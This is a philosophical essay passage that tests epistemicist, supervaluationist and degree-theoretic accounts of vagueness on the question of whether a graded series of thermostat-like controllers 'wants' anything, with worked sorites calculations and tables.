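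"Wants" poses a harder problem for epistemicists than "tall" does. Speakers have compared people of nearly every height, but the speakers who shaped the meaning of "wants" were talking about people and animals, not heating machines with a dial for present worth set to 0.3. Height is also a single quantity, whereas the controllers have six dials, which the engineer could have turned up in a different order, such as prediction before learning. The way speakers use "wants" would therefore have to fix a sharp boundary across every combination of the six settings, and across all the other machines that anybody might build.

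The epistemicist's best answer is that our use of "want" includes how we are disposed to apply it to machines that nobody has met. We could show people controller 700, explain that it heats an empty house for three evenings before it stops, and ask whether it wants to keep the family warm. Their answers would probably depend on how we described the machine and which others they had just seen, but dispositions this complicated might still settle whether the word applies. Old words also apply to new things without anybody deciding that they should. The first steam locomotive was heavy as soon as somebody built it, although no speaker had called a locomotive heavy before.

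This answer works better for locomotives, which are far from the boundary of "heavy", than for controller 500. It also suggests why the margin might be so wide. People have said very little about machines like these, so a small difference in what they say could change the verdict on a great many of them. An epistemicist can defend the figure of 300 by pointing to how little evidence there is, but the less there is, the harder it is to believe that it determines exactly one line.

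An epistemicist could also argue that nature helps fix the line. According to the encyclopedia, nature may contribute to the meaning of some words, such as names of natural kinds, but is unlikely to do so for a word like "thin". If Arpaly and Schroeder are right that desire is a natural kind in the brain, "wants" may be more like a natural-kind name, and its line might fall between controllers 200 and 201, where learning begins. But then scientists could discover the line. The boundary would be sharp, but our ignorance of it would be ordinary ignorance about desire rather than the special kind that epistemicists invoke.

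### Engineers who say that machines want things

Engineers regularly describe machines as wanting or trying to do things. If the way people use "want" determines where the line falls between systems that want and systems that don't, this habit could move the line. Domosławski gives the reasoning behind this idea. Large changes in how people use a word change its meaning, and any large change consists of many small ones, so it is natural to conjecture that even tiny changes in use shift the meaning slightly, which philosophers call semantic plasticity. The conjecture is plausible, but the reasoning does not prove it, since the meaning could change at only a few of the small steps.

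Suppose the habit spread to everybody and the line fell from 501 to 400. The sentence "controller 450 wants something" would go from false to true without any change in the machine. Williamson distinguishes this kind of change, in what a sentence expresses, from a change in the things the sentence is about. Somebody who had earlier denied that controller 450 wanted anything would still have been right, because she was using the word with its old meaning. Engineers could therefore change which machines people correctly describe as "wanting" things, but they could not give a machine a desire by talking about it.

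Not every use of a word affects its meaning, either. The engineers may be speaking metaphorically, as Searle thinks we do about thermostats, and metaphors do not usually change what a word literally applies to. People call their colleagues dinosaurs without changing which animals are dinosaurs. Engineers may also have developed a technical sense of "wants" that leaves the ordinary one unchanged, much as computer scientists did with "memory". An epistemicist will say that there is a fact about whether engineers speak literally. But a metaphor can become literal over many years, so nobody can probably find the exact point at which their use begins to affect the ordinary meaning.

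### A boundary that moves when we look

Graff, who later published under the name Fara, accepts bivalence and a boundary that nobody can find, but she explains our ignorance of it differently. On her theory, the boundary shifts with what matters to the speaker, and it can never be at the place the speaker is examining.

She starts with adjectives such as "expensive". On her account, calling a car expensive means that it costs significantly more than is typical, and what counts as significant depends on people's interests, including their interest in not wasting effort. When someone compares two cars whose prices differ by a penny, treating them differently is more trouble than it is worth, so the cars are the same for that person's purposes, and either both are expensive or neither is. The boundary can still lie between two cars that the person is not comparing.

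Graff illustrates this with an eccentric art collector who keeps paintings in red pigments in one room and those in orange pigments in another. Someone gives her a painted band that changes gradually from red to orange. If she cuts it in half without thinking and hangs the halves in different rooms, she can truly say that the red half is in the red room and the orange half in the orange one. If she pauses over exactly where to cut, she sees how similar the two sides are and can no longer put one in each room.

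Graff's theory explains why the step premise is appealing, which Williamson's does not. On her theory, each of the premise's thousand claims is true while we are considering it, so whichever one we check seems fine, although they are never all true together. In Baumgaertner's model, testing a case can also move the boundary, but only by adding to the judge's stored examples, whereas on Graff's theory the judge only has to attend to a similarity.

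Extending Graff's theory to "wants" takes some work. She develops it for adjectives, which come with a scale such as height or cost, and admits that nouns like "heap" would need separate treatment. "Wants" is a verb, and "wants more" normally compares the strength of desires rather than the degree to which two things count as wanters. We would need a quantity that wanters have significantly more of, and people who disagree about desire will disagree about which quantity that is.

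On Dennett's intentional stance, whether a controller wants something may depend on our interests, much as whether something is expensive does. If we ascribe desires in order to predict behaviour, we can ask how much the ascription improves our predictions and whether the improvement is worth the trouble. A householder who has never seen the program may predict controller 600 best by supposing that it wants the house warm. The same supposition may not improve the predictions of the engineer who wrote the program.

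The two ideas differ over what moves the line. If talk of desire serves prediction, then comparing controllers 500 and 501 should not move the line unless it changes what we need to predict. For Graff, the comparison itself can move it. Someone could accept the predictive idea and still think that, for any fixed purpose, there is an unknown line that does not move.

Both ideas also imply that whether an intermediate machine wants anything depends partly on the speaker's interests. This is easy to accept about "expensive" but uncomfortable for wanting, because a creature's thirst does not seem to depend on anybody else's interests. Graff can limit the discomfort, since clear cases stay clear under any permissible standard. A thirsty man wants water whatever the speaker's interests are, and only machines like controller 500 could gain or lose their wants when those interests change.

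### Is so exact a line believable?

Many people find it incredible that anything makes controller 501 a wanter and controller 500 not. Ignorance also seems the wrong diagnosis. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, contrasts two questions that we are reluctant to answer: whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in our galaxy, and whether a glass that is two-thirds full is pretty full. He thinks that someone who knew all the relevant facts would answer the first but would still refuse to say yes or no to the second. An epistemicist will reply that if there is a line, its position is one of the relevant facts, so anyone who knew them all would answer both. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already believe in the line. Wright makes a fairer point on the epistemicist's behalf. He says that we observe hesitation and disagreement, and that the claim that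 there is no fact is already a theory about them.

Domosławski answers the charge of incredible exactness. Suppose a rival says that use is too coarse to select 501 and instead permits every line from 201 to 800. Then use must be fine enough to permit 201 but not 200, and 800 but not 801, so the rival has replaced one exact point with two. She can say that the edges of the permitted range are also vague, but then she must explain that vagueness, while the epistemicist's explanation applies unchanged at every level.

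Domosławski's other reply is that logic has a better record than philosophical intuition, so we should trust classical logic when it implies that there is a line. The alternatives do have drawbacks. Supervaluationists accept that some controller is the first to want something, but say that this is true of no particular controller. Many degree theorists have to give up bivalence, and often some classical laws too. An epistemicist asks us to accept only one surprising claim about words.

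For "tall", this seems to me a strong case.

The case for epistemicism is weaker for "wants", because a sharp line is harder to believe in here. The way people use the word would have to fix one boundary across six dials for machines that speakers have hardly ever discussed, and philosophers who agree about how each machine works still disagree about which features matter. This does not refute epistemicism, because a line that depended on countless half-formed dispositions would seem just as implausible to speakers if it existed as if it didn't. Anyone who rejects the line has to say what else is wrong with the step premise, and whether that answer leaves less unexplained.

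## Supervaluationism: a line somewhere, but at no particular step

Supervaluationists agree with epistemicists that the step premise is false, but they deny that it fails at any particular pair of controllers. On their view, speakers have never settled which of many exact lines the word "wants" follows, so there is no hidden line. A sentence about the controllers is true if it comes out true wherever the word's meaning allows us to draw the line, false if it comes out false wherever the meaning allows us to draw it, and otherwise neither.

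### Unfinished meanings

Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, gave an early and thorough statement of the theory. He regards vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word. Suppose a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and the word has no other rules. Then nothing settles whether 14 is nice, and studying 14 more closely would not help. Somebody could add a rule that settles it, which would complete the word's meaning without changing it, because every number that was already nice, or already not nice, would stay that way.

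A sharpening is one acceptable way of completing a vague word's meaning. It has to agree with the word's clear cases, so no sharpening of "wants" can count controller 100 as wanting something or controller 900 as wanting nothing. It also has to respect links between cases. In Fine's example, if we count Herbert, a borderline case, as bald, we must also count a man with fewer hairs as bald. Likewise, a sharpening that counts controller 500 as wanting something must also count controller 501, so it can't include 500 and 502 but leave out 501.

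Other links connect different words. Fine imagines a blob on the border of pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing is both colours all over, but "the blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false. Each part of both sentences is neither true nor false, so the parts alone cannot explain the difference. The difference arises because some ways of sharpening the words together make the blob both pink and small, but none makes it both pink and red.

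Supervaluationism helps with the invented word "inert", for things without wants. The word caused trouble for epistemicists because Williamson's rule for evenly balanced cases could make controller 500 neither a wanter nor inert. A supervaluationist sharpens "wants" and "inert" together, so that "inert" stops applying exactly where "wants" starts. Controller 500 is then one or the other on every sharpening.

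### Four places for the line

Suppose there are only four acceptable sharpenings, on which wanting begins at controller 201 (any learning), 401 (any prediction), 601 (any change of course when an outcome loses its value) or 800 (the full capacity for such changes).

| Sentence | Line at 201 | Line at 401 | Line at 601 | Line at 800 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 100 wants something | False | False | False | False | False |
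| Controller 500 wants something | True | True | False | False | Neither |
| Controller 900 wants something | True | True | True | True | True |
| Controller 500 wants something or it doesn't | True | True | True | True | True |
| If controller 500 wants something, so does 501 | True | True | True | True | True |

It is odd that "controller 500 wants something or it doesn't" is true when neither half is. Fine defends this by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing and somebody says "John went to the bank". The sentence is true if "bank" means the side of a river and false if it means a place that keeps money. But "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings, so we can accept it without asking which one the speaker had in mind. Fine calls this a principle of non-pedantry, since a sentence can be true without our deciding exactly what we mean by it.

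### Six hundred places for the line

Four lines are probably too few. If the word's meaning leaves it open whether wanting begins at controller 201 or 401, it is hard to see what would exclude 350. If the line can fall anywhere from 201 to 800, there are 600 sharpenings. Controller 201 wants something on one of them, controller 799 on all but one, and controller 500 on half. A degree theorist might read the half as a degree of truth, but a supervaluationist considers only whether the sharpenings all agree. They disagree about every controller from 201 to 799, so these 599 machines are the borderline cases.

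The upward argument uses a thousand claims of the form "if controller n wants nothing, neither does controller n + 1". Each of them fails only if the line falls at n + 1:

- For n from 0 to 199, no sharpening puts the line there, so these 200 claims are true.
- For n from 200 to 799, exactly one sharpening puts the line there, so these 600 claims are neither true nor false.
- For n from 800 to 999, no sharpening puts the line there, so these 200 claims are true.

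None of the thousand claims is false, but the step premise, which says that all of them hold, is false because each sharpening makes one of them fail. "Some step makes the difference" is therefore true. The argument is valid and controller 0 does want nothing, but it is unsound because the step premise is false.

Fine offers two reasons why people nevertheless find the step premise tempting. First, any particular breaking point seems arbitrary. He points out that this has nothing to do with vagueness, since it seems just as arbitrary which straw breaks a camel's back. Second, the step that makes the difference differs from one sharpening to another. Someone who looks for a step that fails on all of them will not find one, and may conclude that no step ever fails.

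### Can a line exist at no particular place?

Supervaluationists have to distinguish two claims that sound alike:

- It is true that some step makes the difference.
- There is some step of which it is true that it makes the difference.

Supervaluationists accept the upper claim and reject the lower one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they hold that only the lower claim means that "wants" has a sharp boundary.

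The distinction is familiar from talk about desire. A man at the kerb can want a taxi without wanting any particular one. But this does not make the claim about controllers much easier to accept. We allow his desire to be unspecific because he has not got a taxi yet, whereas all thousand steps are already specified. If one of a thousand boxes contains a coin, there must be a particular box that contains it. Supervaluationists have to say that "some step makes the difference" can be true even though no particular step can truly be said to make it.

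Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), grants that such consequences are counterintuitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that we should accept them because the theory does better overall than its rivals. The encyclopedia calls this defence risky, and her case does depend on how bad the rivals are.

With "wants", she has an advantage over the epistemicist, because she only has to believe that the way people talk permits a range of lines, not that it selects one. Speakers also don't need to have heard of any of these lines. Fine thinks that people grasp the sharpenings of a word all together, as whatever satisfies certain conditions, just as someone can understand what a precise shade of red is without being able to specify one. A child can therefore understand "wants" without knowing what a learning rate is.

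Wright raises a difficulty about ignorance, which García-Carpintero quotes and tries to answer. Applied to the controllers, it concerns the sentence "nobody can know exactly where the line between wanters and non-wanters falls", which seems plainly true. But if we sharpen "wants" so that it begins at 401, anyone can know where the line falls. The same goes for every other sharpening, so the sentence is true on none of them. García-Carpintero thinks supervaluationists have a well-motivated answer, which depends on how the vague word occurs in the sentence. On a natural version of this answer, a sentence about what people know concerns their knowledge as they would express it with the ordinary vague word, so we cannot replace that word with a precise one. This seems right, but supervaluationists then need a rule for when sharpening is legitimate.

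### Reasoning with "definitely"

Supervaluationists say that controller 900 definitely wants something, meaning that it does so on every sharpening. Controller 500 neither definitely wants something nor definitely wants nothing. Williamson objects that when we add this word to the language, some ordinary ways of reasoning stop working. Consider this argument:

- Suppose that controller 500 wants something.
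- If that is true, it is true on every sharpening, so controller 500 definitely wants something.
- But controller 500 does not definitely want something.
- Therefore the supposition was wrong, and controller 500 wants nothing.

The same reasoning, starting from the assumption that controller 500 wants nothing, leads to the conclusion that it wants something. These conclusions contradict each other, so something in the reasoning must be wrong. Supervaluationists identify truth with truth on every sharpening, so they accept the move from "it wants something" to "it definitely wants something". They therefore have to give up the last step, which rejects an assumption because it leads to a contradiction.

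Reasoning by cases fails too. Controller 500 either wants something or doesn't. From the claim that it does, it follows that it definitely does, and from the claim that it doesn't, it follows that it definitely doesn't. If reasoning by cases were valid, we could conclude that controller 500 isn't a borderline case, and the same argument would show that nothing is.

Fine had already noticed in 1975 that "definitely A" follows from A, although "if A, then definitely A" is not a logical truth. For example, on the sharpening that begins at 401, controller 500 wants something but does not definitely want something. For the simple case where "definitely" is not itself vague, he also gives a replacement rule, which lets us conclude "if definitely A, then B" when B follows from A. In this example, the rule gives only the harmless statement that if controller 500 definitely wants something, it definitely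 wants something.

As Cobreros (2011) explains in *Supervaluationism and Classical Logic*, the same conclusions follow from the same premises in supervaluationist and classical logic as long as "definitely" is absent, and the theory's opponents emphasise what happens when it is present. Keefe answers, in words J. R. G. Williams quotes, that these features are "acceptable". Her answer is easier to accept because people rarely use "definitely" in this technical sense when they argue about anything other than vagueness.

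However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Graff found similar failures without the technical word, if we let the links between cases help determine what follows from what. For example, only one of the 600 sharpenings makes "controller 500 wants nothing and controller 501 wants something" true, so the sentence cannot be true on all of them. Its denial is not true either, because it is false on that one sharpening, so we cannot deny the sentence even though it cannot be true. A careful reasoner can avoid such failures by not making suppositions about borderline cases, but they are still awkward for a theory whose main attraction is that it keeps classical logic.

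### Borderline cases of borderline cases

A range of lines from 201 to 800 has two exact edges, as Domosławski objected on the epistemicist's behalf. These edges also bring the paradox back, because it seems that if one controller definitely wants nothing, the next one definitely wants nothing too.

The usual response is that "definitely wants" is vague too, which is an example of higher-order vagueness. Fine thinks that most, if not all, vague words in ordinary language have borderline cases of borderline cases. He applies the original idea again, so there can be several acceptable ranges of lines, just as there are several acceptable lines. Suppose the acceptable ranges are 201 to 800, 221 to 780, and 241 to 760.

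- Controller 500 is a borderline case on all three ranges, so it is definitely a borderline case.
- Controller 230 is a borderline case on the two wider ranges, but on the range from 241 to 760 it simply wants nothing. It is therefore neither true nor false that controller 230 is a borderline case.
- Controller 200 wants nothing on every line in every range.

A sharp boundary remains between controllers 200 and 201. To blur it, we would need several acceptable sets of ranges, then several acceptable collections of those sets, and so on. Fine says there seems to be no natural place to stop, although our intuitions fail after two or three rounds. He suggests they may fail because our understanding of vague language is largely confused, and we see blurred boundaries without seeing clear boundaries to the blur.

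He also compares "red", which is vague mostly because it has ordinary borderline cases, with "few", where it is less clear which cases are borderline. "Wants" is probably more like "few", since people disagree about whether even a bare thermostat is a clear case.

Williamson argues that higher-order vagueness also shows that truth on every sharpening is not truth. People ordinarily expect "controller 500 wants something" to be true if and only if controller 500 wants something. Truth on every sharpening does not behave this way, because on the sharpening where wanting begins at controller 401, controller 500 wants something although the sentence is not true on every sharpening. In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Williamson, Vagueness* (2020) quotes, Williamson finds it "overwhelmingly plausible" to identify ordinary truth with the property that meets people's expectation.

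Fine recognises both kinds of truth. The kind people expect is as vague as the sentence it applies to, and he defines a sentence as true in his own sense if it is definitely true in the expected sense. *The T-schema and its semantic derivation* reports that he keeps the two separate because he wants the language in which we state the theory to be less vague than the language it is about. The philosophers Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin reject this reasoning and hold that "true" is vague too. They can keep the ordinary principle about truth, but they can no longer say simply that borderline sentences are not true.

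Keefe still identifies truth with truth on every acceptable sharpening, and adds that it is vague which sharpenings are acceptable. According to the abstract of a talk on the problem, listed in University of Oxford's *The Ockham Society* (2020), she handles this with a hierarchy of languages. On her account, we describe the vagueness of "wants" in a second language, in which "acceptable" is vague, and describe the vagueness of "acceptable" in a third. The speaker prefers to stay in one language and consider many candidate models at once, repeating this for each further level of vagueness. *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness*, an article in a St Andrews student journal, argues that Keefe's theory does not survive the problem.

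With her hierarchy, Keefe never has to name an exact edge, but she also cannot say exactly which sentences are true. That is a serious fault only if we expect an exact theory of inexact words. It makes little difference to controller 500, which is a borderline case on any plausible range. Fine himself has since proposed a different approach, on which vagueness concerns a whole range of cases, not just a single one.

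### Are theories of desire sharpenings?

The lines at 201, 401, 601 and 800 come from different ideas about what wanting requires. If we treat them as sharpenings, we assume that each is an acceptable way of making one vague word precise. People who hold these ideas may reject that assumption. Arpaly and Schroeder believe they have found out what desire is, much as chemists found out what water is. If they are right, someone who says that wanting begins at 601 is mistaken, rather than sharpening the word differently.

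Disagreement among philosophers does not settle this. Eighteenth-century chemists disagreed about whether a burning candle takes something out of the air, but it does. "Controller 500 wants something" could likewise be true even though many able philosophers deny it.

Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, an article about vague moral words, describes how nature could settle the question. Suppose a word refers to whichever group of things best combines fitting the way people use the word with being a real grouping in nature. If only one natural group comes close to our use of "orangutan", the word refers to that group even if nobody could say exactly which apes belong to it. But Dougherty also imagines Jasmine, an ancestor of all living orangutans who differs from them slightly in her genes. If a group that includes Jasmine is no more and no less natural than one that leaves her out, nothing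 settles whether she is an orangutan.

If "wants" works in this way, the acceptable lines depend on what scientists discover about desire, as these four possibilities show.

| What lies behind the word "wants" | Acceptable lines | Does controller 500 want anything? |
|---|---|---|
| No natural kind | Any from 201 to 800 | Neither true nor false |
| One natural kind: learning from reward | 201 | Yes |
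| One natural kind: acting on what outcomes are now worth, with the amount left open | Any from 601 to 800 | No |
| Both of these kinds, equally natural | 201, and any from 601 to 800 | Neither true nor false |

If learning from reward is the only natural kind, the line is sharp and supervaluationism is unnecessary. If acting on present worth is the only one, the word is still vague and the method applies, but controller 500 is not a borderline case. The theory gives the answer people usually expect of it only if several kinds are equally good or there are none.

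One way to tell sharpenings from rival claims is to ask whether we could settle the matter by decision. Fine says that gaps due to vagueness are the ones that people can close by extending a word's meaning without changing it. A parliament can decide that adulthood begins at 18 or at 21 without being mistaken about what adults are. But if engineers decided that wanting begins at controller 601, Schroeder would presumably object that they were now talking about something else.

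Theorists of desire also argue from counterexamples, such as the woman who tends to stutter but does not desire to, and this makes their disagreement look more like a dispute over facts than a choice among conventions. But many of these counterexamples concern clear cases, which every acceptable sharpening has to get right. They show that some theories are not acceptable sharpenings, but not that only one is.

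This requirement excludes several theories. The simplest action-based account counts controller 0 as a wanter, and Searle's view implies that controller 1,000 is not one. Dretske's condition, that what a creature has learned should control what it does, also fails. Learning has some influence on choices in controllers 201 to 799, but none from controller 800 onwards, where prediction and present worth determine choices completely. On a literal reading, controller 799 could therefore want something when controller 800 could not, which breaks the link between neighbours. The reward theory avoids this because controller 800 still learns from reward, so that theory better supports a line at 201.

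So the clear cases can rule out some theories of desire while the remaining theories are equally acceptable about controller 500. Anyone who calls "controller 500 wants something" neither true nor false is claiming that at least two of the remaining theories give different answers about it and that nothing favours one over the others. Someone unsure of that should also be unsure whether the question has an answer we don't know or no answer.

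### Dennett on "no fact of the matter"

Dennett makes a remark that sounds like supervaluationism. He says that in some degenerate cases there is "no fact of the matter" about precisely what a person believes and wants. He has in mind people who seem to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving themselves, where the intentional stance gives no clear and stable verdict. (He also calls the thermostat "degenerate", but the remark is not about thermostats.)

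A man throws away his cigarettes every night, saying he wants to give up smoking, and buys more every morning. On one interpretation, he wants to stop and keeps giving in. On another, he wants to go on smoking and to think of himself as someone who is trying to stop. Dennett allows that two such interpretations may be about equally good and better than any others. If we treat them like sharpenings, it is neither true nor false that the man wants to stop. But it is true that he wants something, because he has desires on both interpretations.

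This case therefore concerns what a person wants, whereas the question about controller 500 is whether it wants anything at all. Completing the meaning of "wants" would not help with the smoker either, because the gap comes from his behaviour, which does not fit any one pattern perfectly. Fine makes a similar distinction. If you press your hand against your eyes and see stars, "I see many stars" may be a vague description of a precise experience. In that case, he thinks you either see many stars or you don't. But if the experience itself is vague, he thinks this law of logic, the law of excluded middle, should fail. Supervaluationism is a theory of vague words, so it would need some addition to cover desires that are themselves indefinite.

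Dennett comes closer to the question about controllers when he considers separating the systems that really have beliefs and desires from those that we just find it useful to treat as if they did. He says that this sorting would never end unless somebody ended it "by fiat". A supervaluationist would likewise say that choosing one line from the 600 takes a fiat. But Dennett doesn't conclude that the status of simple systems is unsettled. He proposes that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

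Dennett leaves open how reliable and how detailed the predictions must be, so sharpenings could be applied to his view here. Each could set a different standard of predictive success, and controller 500 might meet some standards and not others. Dennett insists that there are objective facts about how well the stance works, and about when and why there is no fact about a person's desires. An engineer could therefore measure how much better she predicts controller 500 by treating it as wanting a warm house. She could work out from her measurements which standards it meets, but not which standard to use.

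## Degree theory: wanting as partly true

Degree theorists hold that "controller n wants something" gradually becomes true as n rises, from degree 0 (completely false) to degree 1 (completely true), so they need no line between wanters and non-wanters.

### Strength, machinery and truth

"How much does it want?" has several meanings, and degree theory is about only one of them.

- Strength is how much a thing wants something, such as how strongly a controller favours the greenhouse.
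- Machinery is how much of the equipment for wanting a thing has, such as learning, prediction and foresight.
- Truth is how true it is to say that the thing wants anything at all.

A person with only a slight desire for coffee still wants something, so the strength of a desire can differ from the degree to which it is true that someone has one. A controller's machinery can also improve without changing how true it is that the controller wants something. Controllers 1 to 200 gain memory while it stays completely false that they want anything, and controllers 901 to 1,000 gain foresight when it is already completely true that they want something.

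This weakens one argument for degrees of truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, baldness comes in degrees, so if John is balder than Jo, "John is bald" is truer than "Jo is bald". But a man of 2.1 metres is taller than a man of 2 metres, and it is fully true of both that they are tall. So the comparison supports degrees of truth only among borderline cases.

Whether someone wants something can still depend on how strongly they are drawn to it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how badly one has to want cheese for it to count as wanting cheese. Someone who would eat a piece from their own plate but wouldn't reach across the table for it may be a borderline case.

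### Working the numbers

Suppose that "controller n wants something" is completely false up to controller 200, completely true from controller 800, and rises evenly in between:

- degree of truth = (n − 200) / 600

Controller 350 gets 0.25 and controller 500 gets 0.5. The degree of "controller n wants nothing" is 1 minus this figure.

We also need a rule for "if A, then B". The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed one that many degree theorists use. The conditional is completely true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise its degree is

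- 1 − (degree of A − degree of B)

In the claim "if controller 500 wants nothing, neither does controller 501", the "if" part is true to degree 0.5 and the rest to degree 0.4983, so the whole claim is true to degree 0.9983, or 1 − 1/600. The same is true of all 600 claims from controller 200 to controller 799. The other 400 claims are completely true.

Each of the 600 claims therefore falls short of complete truth by 1/600, and the shortfalls add up to 1. This is the difference in degree of truth between "controller 0 wants nothing", which is completely true, and "controller 1,000 wants nothing", which is completely false.

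Degree theory explains well why the steps seem harmless, since each claim is so nearly true that people take it for true. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives everyday examples of the same mistake, such as thinking that it never matters whether we do an unwelcome task today or tomorrow, or that one chocolate makes no difference to a dieter's weight.

### What should a valid argument preserve?

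If premises can be slightly less than true, we have to decide what makes an argument valid. One option is to count an argument as valid if its conclusion is completely true whenever all its premises are. The upward argument is then valid but unsound, because 600 of its premises are not completely true. But this standard leaves open how true the conclusion must be when the premises are almost true.

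In 1976, Kenton Machina proposed a stricter standard, on which a valid argument never has a conclusion less true than its least true premise. Even a single step of the upward argument fails this test. "Controller 500 wants nothing" is true to degree 0.5 and the conditional is true to degree 0.9983, but the conclusion, "controller 501 wants nothing", is true only to degree 0.4983. The fault is therefore in the reasoning, which loses a little truth at each step and all of it over 600 steps.

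Machina's standard rejects modus ponens, which is a drawback. It also seems too strict compared with reasoning under uncertainty. Suppose a lottery has 600 tickets, one of which will win. We can be almost certain of each ticket that it will lose. These premises together entail that every ticket will lose, so the reasoning is valid, but we know the conclusion is false because one ticket will win. Our small doubts about the premises add up.

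Ernest Adams proved that the improbability (1 minus the probability) of a valid argument's conclusion can never exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. A valid argument with ten premises, each with a probability of 0.9, can therefore have a conclusion with a probability of 0.

Edgington applies this idea to vagueness. She gives sentences "verities", which are degrees of closeness to clear truth, and holds that they obey the same rules as probabilities. We can write each step as "it is not the case that controller n wants nothing and controller n + 1 wants something". Each of the 600 middle steps then has a verity of 1 − 1/600, like the claim that a particular lottery ticket will lose. The 600 shortfalls sum to 1, which is just enough for the conclusion to have a verity of 0. The argument is valid, and no single premise contributes much to the fall in verity.

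Edgington's theory also deals better than Łukasiewicz's with the general step premise, which says that all thousand claims hold. On the usual rule, a general claim is as true as its least true instance, so the step premise is true to degree 0.998. That seems too high for a premise that is inconsistent with two completely true sentences taken together, "controller 0 wants nothing" and "controller 1,000 wants something". On Edgington's theory the step premise has a verity of 0, just as there is no chance that every ticket will lose.

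It is less clear what a verity is. An engineer who has read all six dials still gives "controller 500 wants something" a verity of 0.5, so a verity cannot be a measure of ignorance. Decock and Douven (2017) point out that Edgington does not explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They propose that verities derive from relations among our concepts, which they argue could plausibly give verities the structure of probabilities.

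Edgington also keeps the classical principle that every sentence is true or false, and suggests that verities and classical truth are compatible descriptions of the same thing. *Verities and truth-values* argues against this, on the grounds that classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two are related. The difficulty is that if "it wants something" is either true or false of controller 500, and of every other controller in the series, then there is a first controller of which it is true, which is the sharp line epistemicists accept.

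Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, argues that we cannot understand vagueness without degrees of truth. He thinks a vague word is one that is always almost equally true of very similar cases. The step premise is the stronger claim that neighbouring cases never differ in truth at all. He thinks people accept it because they confuse it with the weaker principle.

Smith counts an argument as valid if its conclusion is at least half true whenever all its premises are more than half true. He reads "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", and gives an "or" sentence the degree of its truer part. With these rules, exactly the same arguments are valid as in classical logic, but the step premises get very different degrees than under Łukasiewicz's rule.

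| n | "Controller n wants something" | Step from n to n + 1, Łukasiewicz's rule | Step from n to n + 1, Smith's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 350 | 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.748 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| 650 | 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| 900 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On Smith's rules, the premises about the steps from 499 and from 500 are exactly half true, which is not true enough to reason from. Smith keeps modus ponens and counts the argument as valid. But he cannot say that these two premises seem true because they are nearly true, so he has to explain their appeal by saying that people confuse them with the weaker principle.

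In *Tolerance and Degrees of Truth*, Cobreros, Égré and colleagues compare Smith's theory with the strict-tolerant approach, which also sets a higher standard for premises than for conclusions. On that approach, a good argument leads from strictly true premises to a conclusion that is true at least in a looser, tolerant sense. Each step along the series is then good reasoning, but we can't use its conclusion as a premise for the next step, because it may be true only in the tolerant sense.

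### Why 0.5 and not 0.48?

The numbers so far depend on an arbitrary choice of where the rise begins. If it began at controller 225 instead of 200, controller 500 would get about 0.48. The way people use "wants" doesn't seem to favour either figure. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Vagueness* calls this the problem of artificial precision.

For "tall" the dispute might be over a few hundredths, but for "wants" it is much larger. The even rise gives the dials for learning, prediction and present worth a third of the total each, which puts controller 500 at 0.5. That figure is a compromise between theories of desire, not a measurement. People who think desire depends mainly on learning could give learning 60% and the others 20% each, and controller 500 would get 0.7. People who agree with Sterelny that it depends mainly on representing the value of outcomes could give present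 worth 60%, and controller 500 would get 0.3.

A degree theorist might reply that the numbers are only a device for calculating which arguments are valid and correspond to nothing in the world. This is consistent, but it gives up the claim that "controller 500 wants something" really is partly true. Smith instead accepts many sets of numbers. Williams's article *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, which shares its title with Smith's book, describes the idea as a language having a "cloud" of acceptable interpretations, none of which is the intended one. Each interpretation assigns precise degrees of truth, but the degrees vary from one interpretation to another.

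"Controller 500 wants something" can then be true to degree 0.3 on one interpretation, 0.5 on another and 0.7 on a third, with no fact about which is right. We can still assert whatever holds on every interpretation, such as that "controller 700 wants something" is truer than "controller 650 wants something".

This resembles supervaluationism, but Smith still needs degrees as well as many interpretations. Each of a supervaluationist's sharpenings has a jump between two neighbouring controllers, where one is a wanter and the other is not. Smith thinks that a vague word has no such jump, so no accurate interpretation of it can contain one.

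### "It does and it doesn't"

The most persistent objection to degree theory concerns sentences with "and" or "or". The usual rule gives an "and" sentence the degree of its less true half, so "Controller 500 wants something and controller 500 wants nothing" is half true, though it looks like a contradiction. "Controller 500 wants something or it doesn't" is also only half true, whereas supervaluationists count it as completely true.

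Comparisons between neighbours cause more trouble. "Controller 500 wants something and controller 501 wants nothing" is true to degree 0.498, though controller 501 has everything controller 500 has and slightly more. The claim that the line falls exactly between them, "controller 500 wants nothing and controller 501 wants something", is half true.

Łukasiewicz's logic has another rule for "and", which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. The contradiction then gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, as it should. But "controller 500 wants something and controller 500 wants something" also gets 0, although it only repeats a half-true sentence. No rule based only on the degrees of the two halves can get both sentences right, because those degrees are the same in both sentences. Edgington's rules avoid the problem because they also depend on how the halves are connected. They give the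 contradiction a verity of 0, the repetition 0.5, and the claim that the line falls between 500 and 501 only 1/600.

One objection to degree theory is that it conflicts with how people ordinarily talk about borderline cases. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, traces this objection to Fine and Hans Kamp in the 1970s and complains that people keep repeating it although others have rebutted it several times. Ordinary talk does give Smith some support, since people asked whether it is raining during a light drizzle do say "it is and it isn't". Stephen Clark goes further and thinks that an ordinary object is typically both bald and not bald to some extent, and that the same holds for any other vague word. *Stephen Clark, the Laws of Logic and the Sorites* replies that we can accept his observation that change is continuous without altering any basic law of logic.

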